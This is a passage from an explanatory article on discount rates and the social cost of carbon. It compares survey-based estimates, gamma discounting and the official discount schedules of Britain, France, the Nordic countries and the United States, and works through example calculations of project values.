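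The most common individual result is about $1, the median is $7, and 77% of people have a figure below the average of $30.5. Dong and colleagues call this average "democracy" because it counts everyone equally, but a vote would probably give a different result. If each person voted for the carbon price closest to their own figure, the median of $7 would win, which is not far from the $5.4 for average preferences.

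They also try three other ways of weighting the results, all of which raise the average.

| Weighting | Average preferences | Average over individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Each person equally | $5.4 | $30.5 |
| Each country equally | $6.7 | $34.0 |
| Countries by economic output | $7.5 | $43.1 |
| More weight to poorer countries | $10.3 | $55.4 |

Counting countries equally gives more influence to small ones such as Israel and the Czech Republic. Weighting by output favours rich ones such as the Netherlands and Sweden, and the last method favours poor ones such as Botswana and Ghana. The figures for all six countries are above average. The choice of weighting changes the result by a factor of less than two, while choosing whether to average preferences or results changes it by a factor of more than five.

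### Why a few very low rates matter more than the spread

This example shows why the number of people with very low rates matters so much. Suppose a tonne of carbon does $1 of damage a year for 300 years. Someone who discounts at 7% values this damage at about $14. The table compares three populations whose average rate is 7%.

| Population | Standard deviation of rates | Average value of the damage |
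|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 7% | 0 | $14 |
| Half at 4%, half at 10% | 3.0% | $17.5 |
| 5% at zero, the rest at 7.4% | 1.6% | $28 |

The third population has a much smaller spread than the second but a much larger average. People with a zero discount rate make up one in 20 of the population, but they value the damage at $300 each and so contribute $15 of the $28 average.

Dong and colleagues find the same pattern across countries. The social cost of carbon is consistently higher in countries where a larger share of people have a ρ or η of zero, but not consistently higher where ρ varies more between people. The premium would shrink considerably if the people with the lowest rates moved towards the average, but would change little if most people's preferences became more alike.

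The estimated social cost of carbon also depends on whether the same people have both a low ρ and a low η. Dong and colleagues get only $13.2 when they give ρ and η separate gamma distributions and treat them as unrelated. In the data, people with a low ρ tend to have a low η, so more people have a combined rate close to zero than this assumption implies. A formula that includes the correlation fails because its discount rate becomes negative before 2100, which makes the social cost of carbon infinite. The $30.5 estimate avoids this problem by using each person's own ρ and η.

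Across the sensitivity tests, the average over individuals is 2.7 to 195 times the figure for average preferences. The 195 comes from a model in which climate change is beneficial at first and harmful later. At the high average discount rate, the early benefits offset most of the later damage, so the figure for average preferences is very small and the ratio is large. The ratio can therefore exaggerate the uncertainty in the average over individuals. For example, when Dong and colleagues weight countries by population in setting the scale, the ratio rises from 5.6 to 14.4, but the average over individuals falls only from $30.5 to $26.1.

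### From private answers to a public carbon price

The $30.5 figure depends on Dong and colleagues' untested assumption that people who are more patient in their private choices are also more patient on society's behalf. It also depends on how they rescale the survey, which affects how many people have a ρ of zero. The 5th percentile of the public's ρ becomes zero because a quarter of the economists chose zero, and they also rule out negative values. The method therefore helps create the group that matters most to the result, although nobody in that group told an interviewer that future welfare should count in full.

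The risk questions are at least as important. If consumption grows by 1.7% a year, the average η of 2.2 contributes 3.7 percentage points to the average discount rate, slightly more than the 3.4 points from ρ. The estimates of η come from people's willingness to take risks, including their choices between hypothetical lotteries. Someone more willing to take risks therefore gets a lower discount rate and a higher social cost of carbon, whatever they think about helping later, richer generations.

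Dong and colleagues find that countries with a higher calculated social cost of carbon tend to have higher carbon prices, as one would expect. But people in those countries are slightly less likely to say they would give 1% of their income to cut emissions, and less likely to support a carbon tax. Dong and colleagues suggest that these answers may reflect frustration with governments. The answers could equally mean that people's patience in private decisions is a poor guide to what they want from climate policy. The $30.5 figure shows how strongly a minority with low rates can affect an average, but it is weak evidence of the carbon price that the world's people would choose.

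### Which projects are sensitive?

Experts' replies also produce a wide range of estimates for the social cost of carbon. Freeman and Groom (2016) imagine a panel of economists who use gamma discounting but cannot agree on the exact distribution of rates. If the panel agrees only on the mean, the social cost of carbon could be anywhere from $5 to $190 per tonne of carbon. If it also agrees on the spread, skewness and thickness of the tails, the range narrows to between $13.6 and $46.1. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest rates, as it does in the survey of the public.

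Freeman and Groom apply the method to two other British cases, the first phase of the High Speed 2 railway and the cost of decommissioning old nuclear power stations. They find that the possible discount rates differ greatly for horizons beyond about 75 years, so a project's sensitivity to the choice of rate depends largely on how much of its value comes after that point.

The next table illustrates this with four simplified projects, each yielding or costing $1 a year during the period shown. It compares a constant rate of 4.03% with gamma discounting that starts at the same rate. These are new calculations, not Freeman and Groom's estimates.

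| Project | Years when benefits or costs occur | Value at constant 4.03% | Value under gamma discounting | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | 10 to 70 | $15.1 | $19.7 | 30% |
| Preventing childhood obesity | 30 to 60 | $5.2 | $7.9 | 51% |
| Nuclear decommissioning | 0 to 120 | $24.6 | $33.0 | 34% |
| Avoiding carbon damage | 50 to 400 | $3.3 | $14.8 | 345% |

The nuclear project lasts longer than the railway but is hardly more sensitive to the choice of method, because much of the spending happens in the first few decades. The choice would matter far more if the owners postponed all the spending for a century. The obesity programme falls in between because its health benefits arrive in middle age but all come within one lifetime. Only the value of avoiding carbon damage changes by a large factor.

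### Britain's falling schedule

In 2003 Britain became the first country to adopt official discount rates that fall with the time horizon. Its headline rate of 3.5% included a ρ of only 0.5% and another percentage point for catastrophic risks. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, later commissioned an independent review after several stakeholders complained that the rate was so high that it unfairly disadvantaged long-term schemes. The resulting report, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), recommended lower rates, which the table shows beside the previous ones.

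| Years ahead | Previous rate | Proposed rate | Proposed rate for social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31 to 75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Later | No standard rate | Separate welfare analysis | Separate welfare analysis |

These are forward rates, so each applies only to the years in its own row. The last column is for projects, such as pandemic preparation, whose benefits come mainly in a disaster.

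To reach 3%, Freeman and Groom keep ρ at 0.5%, raise η from 1 to 1.25 and cut expected growth from 2% to 1.5%. They then subtract half a percentage point because a rare economic disaster would make safe benefits especially valuable. This gives 1.875%, which they round up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' rules. They add the final percentage point for the risk of an average public project.

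Uncertainty, not disagreement about ethics, justifies the decline in both schedules. The steps in the old schedule came from models fitted to past American interest rates. For the new schedule, Freeman and Groom use British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. They find that ordinary fluctuations in growth would barely lower the long-run rate, but the possibility of a long period of much slower growth in Britain lowers it by 0.75 percentage points over a century. Under gamma discounting with their earlier parameters, the forward rate falls by about 2.5 points over the same period.

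In the review, Freeman and Groom treat disagreement about ρ quite differently from Weitzman. Under the previous guidance, officials were supposed to test very long projects with a ρ of zero as well as 0.5%. Freeman and Groom recommend dropping that test, using a single value of ρ, and publishing the undiscounted costs and benefits so that people can debate fairness between generations separately.

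The government has adopted the new headline rate. Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September 2026 that the government would cut the rate to 3% to give transport, housing and other projects with slow returns a "fairer hearing". HM Treasury updated *The Green Book* (2013) on 28 October 2026, according to the manual's update log. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

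Freeman and Groom call the choice of rate a "zero sum game" because the government usually sets budgets before departments choose projects. A lower discount rate moves projects with late benefits up the ranking and pushes others down, but it does not give departments more money.

A lower discount rate also makes long-term costs look larger. Britain has agreed to pay Mauritius for 99 years under a treaty about the Chagos Islands. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), a minister who was asked about the new rate said that the payments had not changed, only their forecast present value. The payments average £101 million a year in today's money. If they were the same every year, their present value would be about £2.9 billion under the previous schedule of discount rates and £3.3 billion under the review's proposed one.

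### France and other countries

France also adopted a falling schedule, which dropped from 4% to 2% after 30 years. In their 2016 paper, Freeman and Groom say that research on uncertainty about the future led both France and Britain to adopt falling rates. France has since changed its approach. The review's technical annexes, also by Freeman and Groom, give a rate of 3.2% until 2070 for an average French project, and most of that rate is a premium for risk.

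In some countries, the discount rate falls mostly because officials reduce the premium for risk. Denmark's rate drops from 3.5% to 1.5% after 70 years, and Norway's from 4% to 2% after 75. In both, removing the risk premium accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the decline, and a lower safe rate accounts for the other half point. Officials can support these lower rates without believing that patient citizens should have more influence over decisions about the distant future.

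### The American reversal

The American government's guidance for analysing regulations, Circular A-4, has reverted to its 2003 version, which tells agencies to report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% was the average inflation-adjusted return on ten-year government bonds over the previous 30 years, and the 7% was an estimate of the pre-tax return on private investment. The circular discusses falling rates for later generations but makes them an optional sensitivity test.

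In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which issues the circular, dropped the 7% rate and updated the bond average. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the default rate rose from 1.7% in the April draft to 2.0% in the final version. An appendix added a schedule of rates that fall over time. The new guidance was to cover proposed rules from March 2024 and most other final rules from January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023).

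In early 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 ordered the withdrawal of the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstated the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency then told its staff to change the discount rate they use. Freeman and Groom listed the 3% and 7% rates as in force in June 2026, and point out that these rates rely on data from before 1975 but none from after 2003.

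A second order withdrew the government's official estimates of the social cost of carbon, along with the 1.5%, 2% and 2.5% discount rates that the Environmental Protection Agency had used. The government still publishes new discount rates every year under another circular, A-94, but OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) specifies that these do not apply to regulatory analysis or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

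The return to the old rates was not based on new evidence about how patient Americans are, but it greatly reduces the weight of distant benefits. A benefit 100 years away has a weight of 0.135 at 2%, 0.050 at 3%, and 0.0009 at 7%.

### One project under different rules

Suppose a project pays $1 million in 30 years, in 100 years and again in 300 years. The table shows what each payment is worth today. All rows use continuous compounding, and gamma discounting uses α = 2.54 and β = 63.08. Ireland's official schedule is a useful comparison because it also starts at about 4% and continues past year 300. Its forward rate falls in steps and is 1.5% from year 276 onward.

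| Rule | Year 30 | Year 100 | Year 300 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 4% | $301,000 | $18,300 | $6 | $320,000 |
| Irish schedule | $301,000 | $31,700 | $453 | $333,000 |
| Gamma discounting | $372,000 | $89,600 | $11,700 | $474,000 |
| British review's proposal | $407,000 | $75,200 | Judged separately | $482,000 before year 300 |
| United States, 3% | $407,000 | $49,800 | $123 | $456,000 |
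| United States, 7% | $122,000 | $900 | Less than 1 cent | $123,000 |

If the project costs $400,000, it passes under gamma discounting, the British proposal and the lower American rate, and fails under the other three. The starting rate matters more here than how fast the rate falls. Moving from 7% to 3% almost quadruples the total, while replacing a constant 4% with gamma discounting raises it by less than half. The payment in year 300 adds little to the total under any rule.

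The result is very different if the project also prevents a disaster in year 300, which raises the last payment from $1 million to $1 billion. That payment has a present value of about $6,100 at a constant 4%, $453,000 under the Irish schedule and $11.7 million under gamma discounting. The gamma figure depends heavily on the lowest rates in the distribution. It drops to $2.9 million if the planner assumes that no reasonable rate is below 1% but keeps the same mean and spread. A project that cost $5 million would then fail, although it would pass easily under the original distribution.
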